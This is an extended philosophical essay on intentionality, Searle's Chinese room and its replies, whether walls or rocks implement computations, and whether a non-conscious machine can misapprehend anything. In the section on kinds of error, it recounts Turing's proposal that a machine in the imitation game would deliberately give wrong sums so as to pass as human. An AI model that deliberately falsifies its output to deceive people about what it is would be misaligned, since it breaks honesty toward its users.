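# Can a symbol-manipulating machine understand, or misunderstand, anything?

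## Intentionality, understanding and symbol manipulation

A digital computer transforms symbols according to rules that take account only of the symbols' form. Philosophers disagree about whether a system that does only this can understand anything, or be mistaken about anything. The best-known case against machine understanding is John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in a language he cannot read by following a rulebook. A less familiar argument is that a machine that is not conscious cannot even be wrong. Its premises are that a subject must apprehend something, or take it to be a certain way, in order to misapprehend it, as when someone mistakes a rope for a snake, and that only a conscious subject apprehends anything. If this argument holds, the complaint that a chatbot "got it wrong" is about how people interpret its output.

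### Aboutness and content

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives further examples of things that have this property, including names, the blue curve that stands for a river on a map, and the needle of a gas gauge. Despite its name, intentionality has no special connection with intending to act. Intentions have it, but so do beliefs, hopes and memories.

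Aboutness is an odd relation, as two examples from Dennett and Haugeland show. A person can want a two-ton diamond even though no such diamond exists, but can only sit next to someone who exists. Aboutness also depends on how its object is described. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but a man who hopes that Jones will marry his sister does not necessarily hope that the Mad Strangler will.

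Philosophers handle cases like Jones by separating the object of a mental state from its content, which is what the state represents about that object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of Ava, who sees the planet Hesperus and believes it is shining. She thinks "Phosphorus" names another planet, and she has no belief that Phosphorus is shining. Both names refer to Venus, so her thoughts about Hesperus and Phosphorus have the same object but different contents.

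Anything with content has a condition for being correct. The belief that the weather in South Bend is dreary is correct if the weather there is dreary and incorrect otherwise. Its content and correctness condition stay the same on sunny days, which is why the belief can be mistaken. A thing with no content can't be correct or incorrect.

The modern use of the term "intentionality" goes back to Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Brentano held that every mental phenomenon has intentionality and no physical phenomenon does. Speaks stresses that this is a substantive claim, which could turn out false, and both halves face apparent counterexamples. Itches and throbbing pains are mental, yet they do not seem to be about anything. One reply is that we feel pain in a particular part of the body, so perhaps it is about that part. The claim that no physical phenomenon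 has intentionality looks harder to defend, because words, maps and gas gauges are about things and nobody thinks they are minds.

### Original and derived intentionality

Brentano's defenders can answer that maps and gauges have only derived intentionality, meaning that they are about something only because someone uses or interprets them that way. The blue curve on the map is about the St. Joseph River because mapmakers and readers use it that way. If everyone agreed to read blue curves as tram routes, the curve would be about trams, and an accurate map would become a wrong one without any physical change.

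The mercury in a thermometer rises with the heat whether or not anyone looks, much as smoke means fire. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, reports that some theories of content try to build the intentionality of minds out of simple regularities of this kind, and that they have had great difficulty in accounting for misrepresentation. For example, a thermometer hung in direct sun may read 45 degrees when the air is at 30. The mercury still matches the heat of the bulb, and the reading is wrong about the air only because somebody hung the thermometer there to measure the air. Without that user, the mercury would still correlate with the heat, but it would be hard to identify any reading as an error.

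A person's belief that it is 30 degrees outside is about the weather without anyone having to interpret it, and on a cooler day it is false no matter how anyone interprets it. Philosophers call this original intentionality. Speaks restates the problematic half of Brentano's thesis as the claim that only mental phenomena have original intentionality. The distinction between original intentionality and the kind that depends on interpretation allows a computer's printout to be about Paris, as a guidebook is, while no state of the computer is about anything on its own.

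Some philosophers reject the distinction between original and derived intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland describe the coin detector in an American vending machine, which goes into a certain state when it accepts a quarter, and sometimes when it accepts a worthless slug. If the device is shipped to Panama and its new owner chose it to accept quarter-balboas, which have the same weight and dimensions as quarters, then American quarters count as slugs. The detector still goes into the same physical state when it accepts a quarter, but that is now a mistake. Nearly everyone would call this derived intentionality. Dennett thinks human beliefs are in the same position, and that a shopping list held in memory has exactly the same status as one on paper. Searle and Jerry Fodor, among others, insist that there is a deeper fact about what a person's state means. If Dennett is right, having only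 derived intentionality is not an objection to machines in particular, since the same is true of people. He would then have to explain what sets the standard for human beliefs, if no user does.

### Symbols that add

The distinction between syntax and semantics comes from logic. *Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) compares a formal system to a game. Its tokens, starting position and legal moves define it completely, so peg solitaire would be the same game played with marbles instead of pegs, or with helicopters on a big enough board.

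Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* contains a very small example of symbol manipulation, which GeoGebra's *The pq-system* states in two lines. The tokens are the letters p and q and a stroke, and x, y and z stand for any rows of strokes.

- Starting strings: `xp-qx-` is allowed for any x, with the same x in both places.
- Rule: from `xpyqz`, one may move to `xpy-qz-`.

Choose two strokes for x and apply the rule twice:

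```
--p-q---        starting string
--p--q----      by the rule
--p---q-----    by the rule
```

Syntax covers only the marks and the permitted changes to them. Semantics begins when someone assigns meanings to the marks. If we read a row of strokes as the number of strokes in it, p as "plus" and q as "equals", the three lines mean 2 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5.

They are all true because every starting string means that x + 1 equals x + 1, and the rule moves from x + y = z to x + (y + 1) = z + 1, which never leads from a truth to a falsehood. The system also reaches every true sum of two positive whole numbers. To get a + b, begin with a strokes for x and apply the rule b − 1 times. The system cannot produce `--p--q-----`, which would mean 2 + 2 = 5, because that string has four strokes before the q and five after. Each starting string has the same number on both sides, and the rule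 adds one stroke to each side. A clerk who knew nothing of arithmetic could run the system by counting marks and would never write down a false sum.

The strings do not determine what they mean, however. If p is read as "equals" and q as "taken from", the last line of the derivation means that 2 equals 3 taken from 5, which is just as true. Haugeland makes a related point with fifteen arithmetical signs, whose meanings can be swapped around in over a trillion ways. The string `=5=1÷` means 9 ÷ 9 = 8 under one code and 1 + 1 = 2 under another. Most codes turn a run of outputs into what he calls "arithmetic salad". He argues that a code that makes them all true is a rare discovery and identifies a real connection between the tokens and the numbers. That seems right but incomplete, because the stroke system shows that more than one reading can succeed.

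### The semantic engine

Haugeland defines a computer as an automatic formal system, a device that makes the moves by itself. His slogan for what this achieves is "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself." He calls a device for which this holds, under some interpretation, a semantic engine, a term he credits to Dennett.

The idea attracted psychologists and philosophers because it might solve an old problem. Good reasoning depends on what thoughts mean, but physical causes seem to work without regard to meaning. Explaining reasoning therefore seemed to require a little person in the head who reads the thoughts and applies the rules to them, and that person's own understanding would remain unexplained. In a semantic engine, no part has to read anything, because each step responds to the form of the symbols, and the forms are arranged so that the steps still respect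 meaning. The computational view of mind is that people are semantic engines too.

Outside mathematics, truth is not enough to pick out an interpretation. Haugeland instead uses the looser requirement that a system's outputs make sense, though he admits that he knows of no satisfactory account of what making sense is. A system that answers "Chicago" when asked for the capital of Illinois makes more sense than one that answers with an irrelevant truth about numbers. If a token appears whenever a rabbit runs past, an interpreter who reads it as a report of a flaming giraffe has probably misread it. An occasional false output is intelligible as a mistake if the system usually succeeds, but if its outputs are wildly false throughout, the interpretation has failed and there is no longer any basis for calling them mistakes.

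Haugeland distinguishes two kinds of argument against the whole programme. According to a "poor substitute" argument, semantic engines will never even behave as if they understood. According to a "hollow shell" argument, they might behave that way but would still lack something, such as consciousness, original intentionality or caring about anything. In 1981 he thought the "poor substitute" kind much more likely to succeed, but conversational AI has since weakened it considerably. The argument from misapprehension is a "hollow shell" argument in which the missing element is consciousness. Haugeland replied to arguments of this form that nobody knows enough about consciousness to be sure that understanding requires it, or that machines will never have it.

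### Consciousness and intelligence

The relevant notion is phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. Intelligence, by contrast, concerns what a system can do, such as solve problems or learn. A chess program can beat strong players, but few people conclude that being the program feels like anything.

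Intentionality seems to be separate from conscious experience. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, so she has a belief about Paris while experiencing nothing. A throbbing pain is felt but perhaps isn't about anything. Some philosophers think that this separation is superficial and that all original intentionality ultimately depends on consciousness. The argument from misapprehension needs some such link, because its premise is a lack of experience and its conclusion is a lack of error. The concept of understanding doesn't settle the matter either, since accounts differ over whether understanding is a matter of ability, an inner model or felt experience.

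### What a language model does

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. It converts each token in its input, a word or part of a word, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Layers of arithmetic transform the vectors, using numerical weights set during initial training, to produce a probability for each possible next token. A program picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, emphasises how much happens around this loop. After the initial training, developers adjust the same weights using human preferences and examples of instructions and responses. Products then connect the model to tools by treating some of its outputs as commands, such as database queries, and feeding the results back as text.

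A language model manipulates symbols in one sense: it takes in and puts out discrete tokens, and a digital computer carries out every step without consulting what the tokens mean. The description fits less well in an older sense. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon claimed in 1976 that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action, and programs in that tradition store symbols explicitly and operate on them by rule. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts such programs with language models, which represent information as vectors. Nothing in a language model's architecture or training explicitly rewards internal symbols, and nobody writes rules for the sentences it produces.

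The vectors in neural networks may contain something like symbolic structure. If a network only added up the vectors for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have identical representations. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks avoid this by binding each word to a role such as subject or object. They hypothesised that the whole representation has the form W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b. Here fᵢ is the vector for an item and rᵢ the vector for its role, ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and W and b rescale and shift the total. When they replaced networks' own representations with ones computed from this formula, behaviour changed little. They found such structure in seven large language models. They could also edit a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer"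 so that the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

The result counts against a sharp opposition between networks and symbols. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion from behaviour, arguing that modern networks combine familiar parts in new ways well enough to weaken an old argument that human thought must use symbols. But this kind of structure is still syntax. It shows that a network tracks which word fills which role, but not whether any of its states is about doctors.

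Lin denies that current models have phenomenal consciousness or human-like understanding, but grants them "functional understanding", roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks. That combination makes the dispute pressing. Suppose a model prints "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The sentence is true as English speakers read it, just as a string of strokes is true when we read it as addition. If the model prints "Sydney" instead, its users read a false sentence, although every computation may have run as designed. Similarly, Haugeland's chess computer can follow its rules of thumb perfectly and still lose, and the standard by which it fails, winning, is one that people brought to the game. Whatever gave a state of the machine content of its own would determine both what makes that state correct and what makes it incorrect. It is therefore hard to settle whether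 such a machine can get anything right without also settling whether it can get anything wrong.

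## The Chinese room and whether rules for symbols can yield understanding

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story of the kind they used, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Most readers conclude that he didn't eat it, though this isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

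Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued against the claim that such a program literally understands the story. He called this position "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind and that the program explains how people think. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

### The man in the room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which to him is just squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third, with rules for handing back certain symbols in response to others. He identifies every symbol by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers.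 Eventually the rules become so good, and he becomes so practised, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Searle also receives stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, the two sets of answers are equally good. Yet he understands the English and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese, although he does everything a computer running the Chinese program would do. He concludes that if running the program gives him no understanding, it can't give a computer any, because the computer has nothing he lacks.

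The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes several precursors to the idea. Leibniz imagined walking into a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts that push one another. In 1948 Alan Turing wrote about a "paper machine", a chess program that a person could carry out by hand without knowing chess. In a 1961 Russian story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to their neighbours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

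### Two forms of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy condenses the 1980 argument into a short reductio:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle's argument is compatible with machines that think. He regards brains as machines, and he allows that artificial neurons, or some quite different Martian chemistry, might also produce understanding. He denies only that running a program is ever enough by itself. The AI researchers Simon and Eisenstadt accept that he refuted the claim that any program with the right behaviour must understand, but they hold that some programmed computers do understand.

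In 1984 Searle gave a more general argument that doesn't mention the room:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

Nearly all the controversy is about the third premise. The thought experiment is usually taken to support it, but Searle calls the premise a "simple logical truth" in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. The stroke system that adds whole numbers suggests why, since its strings are true whether read as addition or as subtraction. If that is enough to establish the premise, the room only illustrates it, and objections to the room do not refute the second argument.

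However, a computer running a program does things that marks on paper don't. David Chalmers parodies Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, that syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and that cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle answers that the same program could run on electronics, on water pipes, or on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, so whatever the physics of one machine contributes does not come from the program. The program guarantees only that each formal stage leads to the next.

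Searle's critics reply that this guarantee is already a pattern of causes and effects. On some theories, a state gets its content from its causal links to other states of the same system, and on others from its links to things outside the system. The third premise is hard to deny for uninterpreted marks, but it holds for running machines only if all these theories are false, so one cannot use it to refute them.

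### Who is supposed to understand

According to the systems reply, Searle should have looked for understanding in the whole system, not in the man. The man is only a component, like a computer's processor. The system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the system as a whole understands Chinese.

Searle responds by having the man memorise the rules and symbols, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The man now contains the entire system, but he still has no idea which Chinese word means hamburger. Searle infers that the system doesn't understand either, because it "is just a part of him".

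That inference, from a person not understanding something to no part of him understanding it, isn't valid as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from the philosopher Jack Copeland: modules in our brains may solve the tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls, though few of us could solve one ourselves. The inference in the original room, from a part to the whole, is no more valid, since no single neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English, though the speaker does.

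A defender of strong AI can therefore reject the first step of the reductio as worded and say that running the program creates understanding somewhere, though not necessarily in whoever follows the rules. To refute this, Searle needs a further premise, which we can call the operator premise: if the person who carries out a program does not understand, then nothing he brings about by doing so understands either. Without it, the thought experiment shows only that the operator doesn't understand Chinese, which most critics grant.

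Searle says several things that might support the operator premise. He finds it absurd that a man might not understand Chinese while the man and some bits of paper together do. He adds that the memorised Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", whereas the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. But this describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, and the two sides disagree about whether the subsystem knows more. He also warns that if inputs, outputs and a program in between are enough for understanding, then stomachs understand, since we can describe digestion as information processing. A critic can reply that stomachs don't answer questions about restaurants. But that reply assumes there is a fact about which programs a stomach runs, and Searle later denied that there is.

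Searle's last complaint is that the systems reply begs the question, because the only evidence that the system understands is that it passes the test whose adequacy is disputed. This is a fair objection to anyone who offers the reply as proof that the system understands. But Searle claimed to have shown that no program could suffice for understanding, so his critics need only show that his argument doesn't establish this.

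In the virtual mind reply, other philosophers suggest that the one who understands may be an agent created by the running program, distinct from both the operator and the physical system. One games console can similarly run two characters with different abilities. David Cole imagines visitors asking the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers won't give Searle's height or his breakfast, and his memories and personality play no part in producing them. If the program also handles Korean, the Korean answers might express different beliefs from the Chinese ones and include a denial of knowing any Chinese, and one operator can't have both sets of traits.

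Ned Block similarly compares the man who has memorised the rules to a case of multiple personality. Tim Maudlin argues that Searle has done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities". Chalmers calls the operator a "demon" who merely makes the causal process happen, so his own conscious states are irrelevant to what the process as a whole is like.

Cole concludes only that if the program creates understanding, the one who understands is not Searle. Characters in a novel also have different traits from their author, but nobody infers from this that they understand anything. So the virtual mind reply gives a good reason to doubt the operator premise, but little reason to believe that a second mind exists. Roger Penrose, who sides with Searle, finds it very implausible that someone carrying out an algorithm could produce a disembodied understanding without being conscious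 of it. Cole has a thought experiment that casts doubt on this intuition. If each of your neurons were conscious, it would find it just as implausible that squirting chemicals at its neighbours helped to produce a person who understands English.

### Cameras and water pipes

Other critics concede that the program in the room understands nothing, but propose adding to it. In the robot reply, the computer controls a body with a television camera and limbs, so that it can learn what a hamburger is by dealing with hamburgers. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply has accepted that thinking isn't just symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes.

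This second point relies on the operator premise again. Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that a man in the robot's head is the wrong causal link between symbols and the world, which doesn't show that every link is wrong. He admitted that nobody knew what the right links are, and explaining them is part of the symbol grounding problem. Searle's first point is harder to answer. Tim Crane endorses a version of the robot reply and accepts that it is incompatible with the idea that thinking is simply symbol manipulation. Anyone who uses the robot reply to defend the possibility of machine understanding must therefore abandon strong AI as Searle defined it.

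The brain simulator reply imagines a program that reproduces every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker while she reads a story and answers questions about it. Searle responds by replacing the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's causal power to produce intentional states.

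The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Searle no longer relies only on his own failure to understand here, because the man now merely helps a physical process along. The judgement rests on a feeling that plumbing can't understand anything. Copeland also detects a fallacy. Searle rightly insists that a simulation need not share the properties of what it simulates, so the operator's failure to understand Chinese while simulating a neural network doesn't show that the network fails to understand it.

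Replacing neurons gradually poses a different difficulty for Searle. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons swapping a person's neurons one by one for chips with the same inputs and outputs. Pylyshyn suggested that on Searle's view, the person would keep talking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. In a later variant, Searle operates the artificial neurons of a patient called Otto by radio from the Chinese room, and Otto's behaviour never changes. Searle could say that Otto's understanding fades gradually, but he would have to explain why it fades when every replacement does the same job as the neuron it replaced.

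Searle often appealed to the fact that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) contrasts the storm with a calculator, because a simulated calculator really does calculate. A simulated mind is like the storm if consciousness requires the biochemistry of brains, and like the calculator if consciousness is a kind of information processing. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) grants that a film of a brain isn't conscious, but denies that this tells us anything about a machine with the same causal organisation as a brain. The same choice arises for understanding, so the rainstorm illustrates Searle's position without giving anyone who doubts it a reason to accept it.

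### How far to trust the intuition

Many critics think the thought experiment merely exploits an intuition. Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" when discussing it. Paul and Patricia Churchland imagined a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Steven Pinker adds that the man is waving the magnet too slowly to produce visible light, and that Searle has likewise slowed computation until we no longer recognise it as understanding.

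A current language model with a hundred billion weights needs roughly two arithmetical operations per weight to produce each token. A man doing one operation a second would spend over six thousand years on a single token. Nobody can picture this in enough detail for the intuition that obviously nothing there understands to be strong evidence. Maudlin argues, though, that speed is not a necessary condition for thinking, and that seems right. The slowness explains how our intuition could mislead us, but it doesn't show that it does.

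The charge also affects some steps of the argument more than others. Larry Hauser objects that Searle moves from "it seems to me that I understand nothing" to "I understand nothing", and that Searle might understand Chinese unconsciously. But Searle, as the room's operator, can't tell anyone in English what a single character refers to, so he fails an ordinary test of understanding as well as an introspective one. The intuition that there is no understanding is much less secure when it concerns the whole system or the water pipes.

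In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment because a program that could converse in Chinese like a person was still science fiction. Language models have largely removed that objection, but they have not changed the reductio. It also applies to neural networks, although the Churchlands and Andy Clark thought such networks might escape an argument aimed at programs like Schank's. An operator can multiply vectors by hand with no more understanding than he needs to match shapes, and he would learn no Chinese from doing so.

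Fluent machines make Searle's position harder to defend. If a system could use language as well as people do in every context and still lack real understanding, then real understanding would make no difference to behaviour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that natural selection could not have favoured it. When critics objected that we know other people's minds only through behaviour, Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to people, not how we know they have it. He still has to explain what real understanding does.

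### Does a wall run WordStar?

In his 1990 address, Searle said that he had conceded too much in the Chinese room argument by taking for granted that a computer at least manipulates symbols. But anything that someone can treat as a 0 or a 1 will serve as a symbol. Block had described logic gates in which 4 volts and 7 volts stand for the two digits, and others made of cats, mice and cheese. Searle remarked that nobody says you can make a carburettor out of pigeons, because we define carburettors by their physical effects, whereas we define computers by an assignment of symbols.

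Searle drew two conclusions. The first was that everything is a computer. The wall behind him, he said, is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. The second, which he thought deeper, was that syntax is not a physical feature, as mass is. Something is a symbol only for someone who treats it as one, just as an object is a chair only for people who use it as one. He argued that nobody could therefore discover that the brain is a digital computer.

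This claim is in tension with the 1984 argument. If a machine has no syntax of its own, defenders of machine understanding have to explain how it gets to semantics from causes and effects rather than from syntax, so the premise that syntax is insufficient has no bearing on their task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a kitchen toaster, which we could describe as rewriting light squares as dark ones, or 0s as 1s, though nobody thinks there is a philosophical problem about getting "from syntax to breakfast".

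Hilary Putnam had worked out the case for universal computation more carefully in 1988. We can match a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07, to an automaton that alternates between two states, ABABABA. The rock is never in the same total physical state twice, so we can label its states in the seven minutes s₁ to s₇. If we define a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton requires. A similar trick works for any automaton without inputs.

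Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that Putnam has matched only the record of a single run. To implement an automaton, an object must be such that if it were in state a, it would go into state b, however it had reached a. It must also mirror the transitions that don't occur on a given run. If something had jostled the rock at 12:03, it might not have followed the automaton's transitions.

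He then shows that these conditions are still too weak. An object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it meets them for every automaton without inputs. Allowing for inputs doesn't fully solve the problem. Imagine a complicated program that tests whether each number it receives is prime and then outputs zero either way. A trivial device that always outputs zero would count as implementing this program if it also had a dial and kept a log of its inputs.

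Chalmers's remedy is to require internal structure. In his combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of components [S¹, S², ..., Sⁿ], and a rule determines the next value of each component from the current values and the inputs. A physical system implements it only if each component corresponds to a separate region and all the transitions hold, including those from combinations of values that never occur. With a hundred two-valued components there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, more than 10³⁰. A computer running WordStar has parts whose causal connections fit such a description, and there is no reason to think that a wall does. In *On implementing a computation* (Chalmers, 1994), he had already concluded from this sort of account that Searle's criticisms fail.

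Searle had anticipated part of this. He thought that a tighter definition, with causal relations between program states, could probably rule out the wall, but that syntax would still depend on an observer. Preston, in a paper on Searle's objections to computationalism, therefore treats observer-relativity as a separate argument from the one about walls. This separate argument has some force. A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high means 1, but "or" if high means 0. Chalmers's conditions permit both readings, but not one on which the gate ignores its inputs. We can choose what to call the symbols, but the causal structure that makes them usable, and therefore whether a given reading fits, doesn't depend on the observer. Georges Rey makes the related point that a property can be missing from the vocabulary of physics without being relative to an observer.

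In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop (2002) tries to revive Putnam's result by asking why transitions that never happen should matter. He grants for the sake of argument that a rock may not implement a whole program, but argues that over a finite period every open physical system goes through the trace of a program running on a particular input. If a computer's run produced an experience simply by going through those states, the rock would have the experience too. He concludes that no functional account can explain feelings or visual experiences. Maudlin had raised a similar worry, that it is hard to see how blocking a currently idle connection could change what a system is experiencing.

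In his 1996 discussion of Putnam, Chalmers had already argued that a wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the same sequence as a person's life without being a cognitive system, since cognition requires being able to function in more than one way. This is convincing for linguistic competence, because someone who could answer only the one question she was asked would not know Chinese. It is less clearly right for momentary experience. So unless understanding requires experience, Bishop's argument does not support the conclusion that computation can't understand anything.

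### Symbols and mapmakers

Recent work on machine consciousness has revived the claim that computation depends on an observer. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) reports Lerchner's version, in which physics contains no symbols until a cognitive agent, the "mapmaker", divides continuous processes into a finite alphabet. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes his framework in more detail. In it, anyone who describes a system as computing must choose what counts as a state, an input and an output, and which physical changes correspond to which steps. The physical facts don't settle these choices, so computation is always "computation-for-an-observer". The mapmaker who makes these choices is a living agent with a metabolism to maintain.

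These choices resemble the choice between "and" and "or", and the same answer applies. An engineer decides which voltages count as 1, but she doesn't decide what the circuit will do. Lerchner's mapmaker is also a cognitive agent with a metabolism, but neither description by itself implies that the agent must have experiences. To conclude that symbols exist only for a conscious being, one would have to show that mapmaking requires consciousness, and the fact that it involves choices doesn't show this. *From Maps to Metabolism* itself holds that the mapmaker view leaves machine consciousness open, as a question about physical implementation. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* agrees that computation would be trivial if it required only a formal pattern under some interpretation, and looks for structure that doesn't depend on an interpreter.

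### Meaning or consciousness

In 1980 Searle's conclusion was about intentionality. By 2010 he said the same thought experiment showed that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this shift.

If the argument is about meaning, the relevant fact is that the operator doesn't know what the Chinese symbols refer to. Defenders of causal theories can accept this and still say the symbols have content, since on their view a state can be about hamburgers without anyone being aware that it is. Dennett accuses Searle of confusing the claim that syntax can't produce semantics with the claim that it can't produce consciousness of semantics. If the argument is instead about consciousness, the relevant fact is that the operator has no experience of understanding Chinese.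 The operator premise is then harder to defend, because he can reliably report only his own experience, and his lack of an experience is poor evidence that nobody else is having it.

Searle later connected meaning with consciousness through his view that any intentional state must be at least potentially conscious. The room can't establish this connection, because the operator has both the meaning and the experience of understanding in English and neither in Chinese. We therefore can't tell from comparing the two cases whether either the meaning or the experience depends on the other.

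Whether Searle's argument is about meaning or only about experience matters for whether a machine can be wrong. In a footnote, he says that "understanding" implies both having intentional states and their being true or successful, and that his argument concerns only having them. Someone who misunderstands a question has intentional states about it too, but false ones. Suppose the operator misreads a rule and hands out the Chinese for "yes" when asked whether the man in the story ate his burned hamburger. The operator is mistaken about the rule, but he hasn't misunderstood the question, because he has no view about what it asks. If Searle's argument about meaning succeeds, running a program can't be enough for misunderstanding either, and he needs no premise about consciousness for that conclusion. If he has shown only that programs don't produce experience, a machine without experience might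 still have false beliefs about hamburgers.

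## The argument that only a conscious subject can misapprehend

If the argument from misapprehension works, a machine that experiences nothing can't have false beliefs. This can be true even though machines seem to go wrong all the time, because the word "mistake" covers at least four different things, and machines uncontroversially make only some of them.

### Four ways of going wrong

Suppose the carrying mechanism of an old adding machine jams, and the machine prints 52 as the sum of 27 and 35. The machine has malfunctioned, meaning that it has failed to work as its makers designed it to. A malfunction needn't produce anything false. The jammed machine will still add 21 and 35 correctly, because that sum involves no carrying.

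A machine that works perfectly can also print something false. If a clerk loads last year's tax table into a payroll program, the program will follow every instruction and print the wrong tax. The output is false under the meaning that the program's users give to the figures.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, made a similar distinction in discussing the objection that machines can't make mistakes. An "error of functioning" comes from a mechanical or electrical fault. Philosophers usually discuss abstract machines, which by definition never break down, so Turing agreed that in this sense machines never make mistakes. An "error of conclusion" can arise only when the machine's output has some meaning. A machine that repeatedly types "0 = 1" commits such errors, and so would one that generalises from evidence, since even a good method of induction sometimes leads to a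 false conclusion.

Turing's paper also contains a wrong sum. He proposed an "imitation game" in which a machine tries to pass for a human being in typed conversation. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the answer, given after about thirty seconds, is 105621 instead of 105721. Turing doesn't remark on this, but he explains later that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, since perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. Such a machine might store the correct sum and print a different one, so its output would be false although nothing inside it had gone wrong. He adds that a mechanical fault would probably show up as a badly chosen mistake.

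Misrepresentation requires a state of the system itself to have content. A woman who believes that the library closes at six, when it closes at five, misrepresents its hours even if she never mentions them to anyone. Whether machines do this is more controversial. A robot vacuum cleaner may steer by a stored map of the living room, so that after someone moves the sofa, it keeps swerving around an empty patch of carpet. If the map is about the room without anyone interpreting it, the robot misrepresents the room. If the map has only derived intentionality, the map is more like a false output that stays inside the machine.

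The traditional example of misapprehension comes from Indian philosophy. A man walking at dusk sees a coiled rope, takes it for a snake and jumps back. He represents the rope falsely, but he is also someone to whom it looks like a snake. Misapprehension doesn't always lead to a bad result. In *The Ways of Error* (2009), Nicholas Rescher imagines someone who has to throw the left-hand switch when a light turns green and the right-hand one when it turns red. If he confuses both red with green and left with right, he will throw the correct switch every time.

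Rescher thinks that machines malfunction but do not err. He argues that an error needs someone to make it, and notes that we say John made an error, not that an error happened to John. Errors also depend on purposes, so it is an error to type "casual" when one means to type "causal". Rescher compares a driver who forgets to fill the tank with a tank that springs a leak. Both cars run out of fuel, but only the forgetful driver has made an error. For Rescher, the crucial difference is how we prevent a repetition, since we instruct people but inspect machines.

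Rescher's reasons concern agency and purpose, and he doesn't mention consciousness in giving them. They would also imply that a conscious creature unable to act voluntarily makes no errors. His practical test is hard to apply to language models, because developers inspect them but also train them on examples of better answers, and that training is at least something like instruction.

### The argument and its ancestors

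The following version of the argument from misapprehension is a reconstruction, not any one philosopher's wording.

1. To misapprehend something is to apprehend it as what it is not.
2. Only a conscious subject apprehends anything.
3. A symbol-manipulating machine, as such, is not a conscious subject. Therefore it cannot misapprehend anything.
4. What cannot be wrong cannot be right either. Therefore such a machine understands nothing.

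This argument goes further than an older complaint about machines, which Turing quotes from a 1949 lecture by Professor Jefferson. Jefferson said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or "be made miserable by its mistakes". His wording suggests that a machine could make mistakes but not feel miserable about them.

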